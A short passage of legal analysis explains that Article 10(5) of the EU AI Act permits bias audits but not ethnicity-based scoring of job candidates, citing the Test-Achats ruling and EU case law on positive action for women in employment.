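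The permission in Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act is best suited to audits and could also cover some corrections during training. It doesn't authorise an employer to score people by ethnicity. Such scoring would still have to comply with EU equality law, under which predictive accuracy is a weak defence. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different prices based on accurate statistics. In employment, the court has allowed preferences for women where they are under-represented and equally qualified, provided the employer also considers each candidate's individual circumstances. An automatic bonus for women would probably fail that condition.
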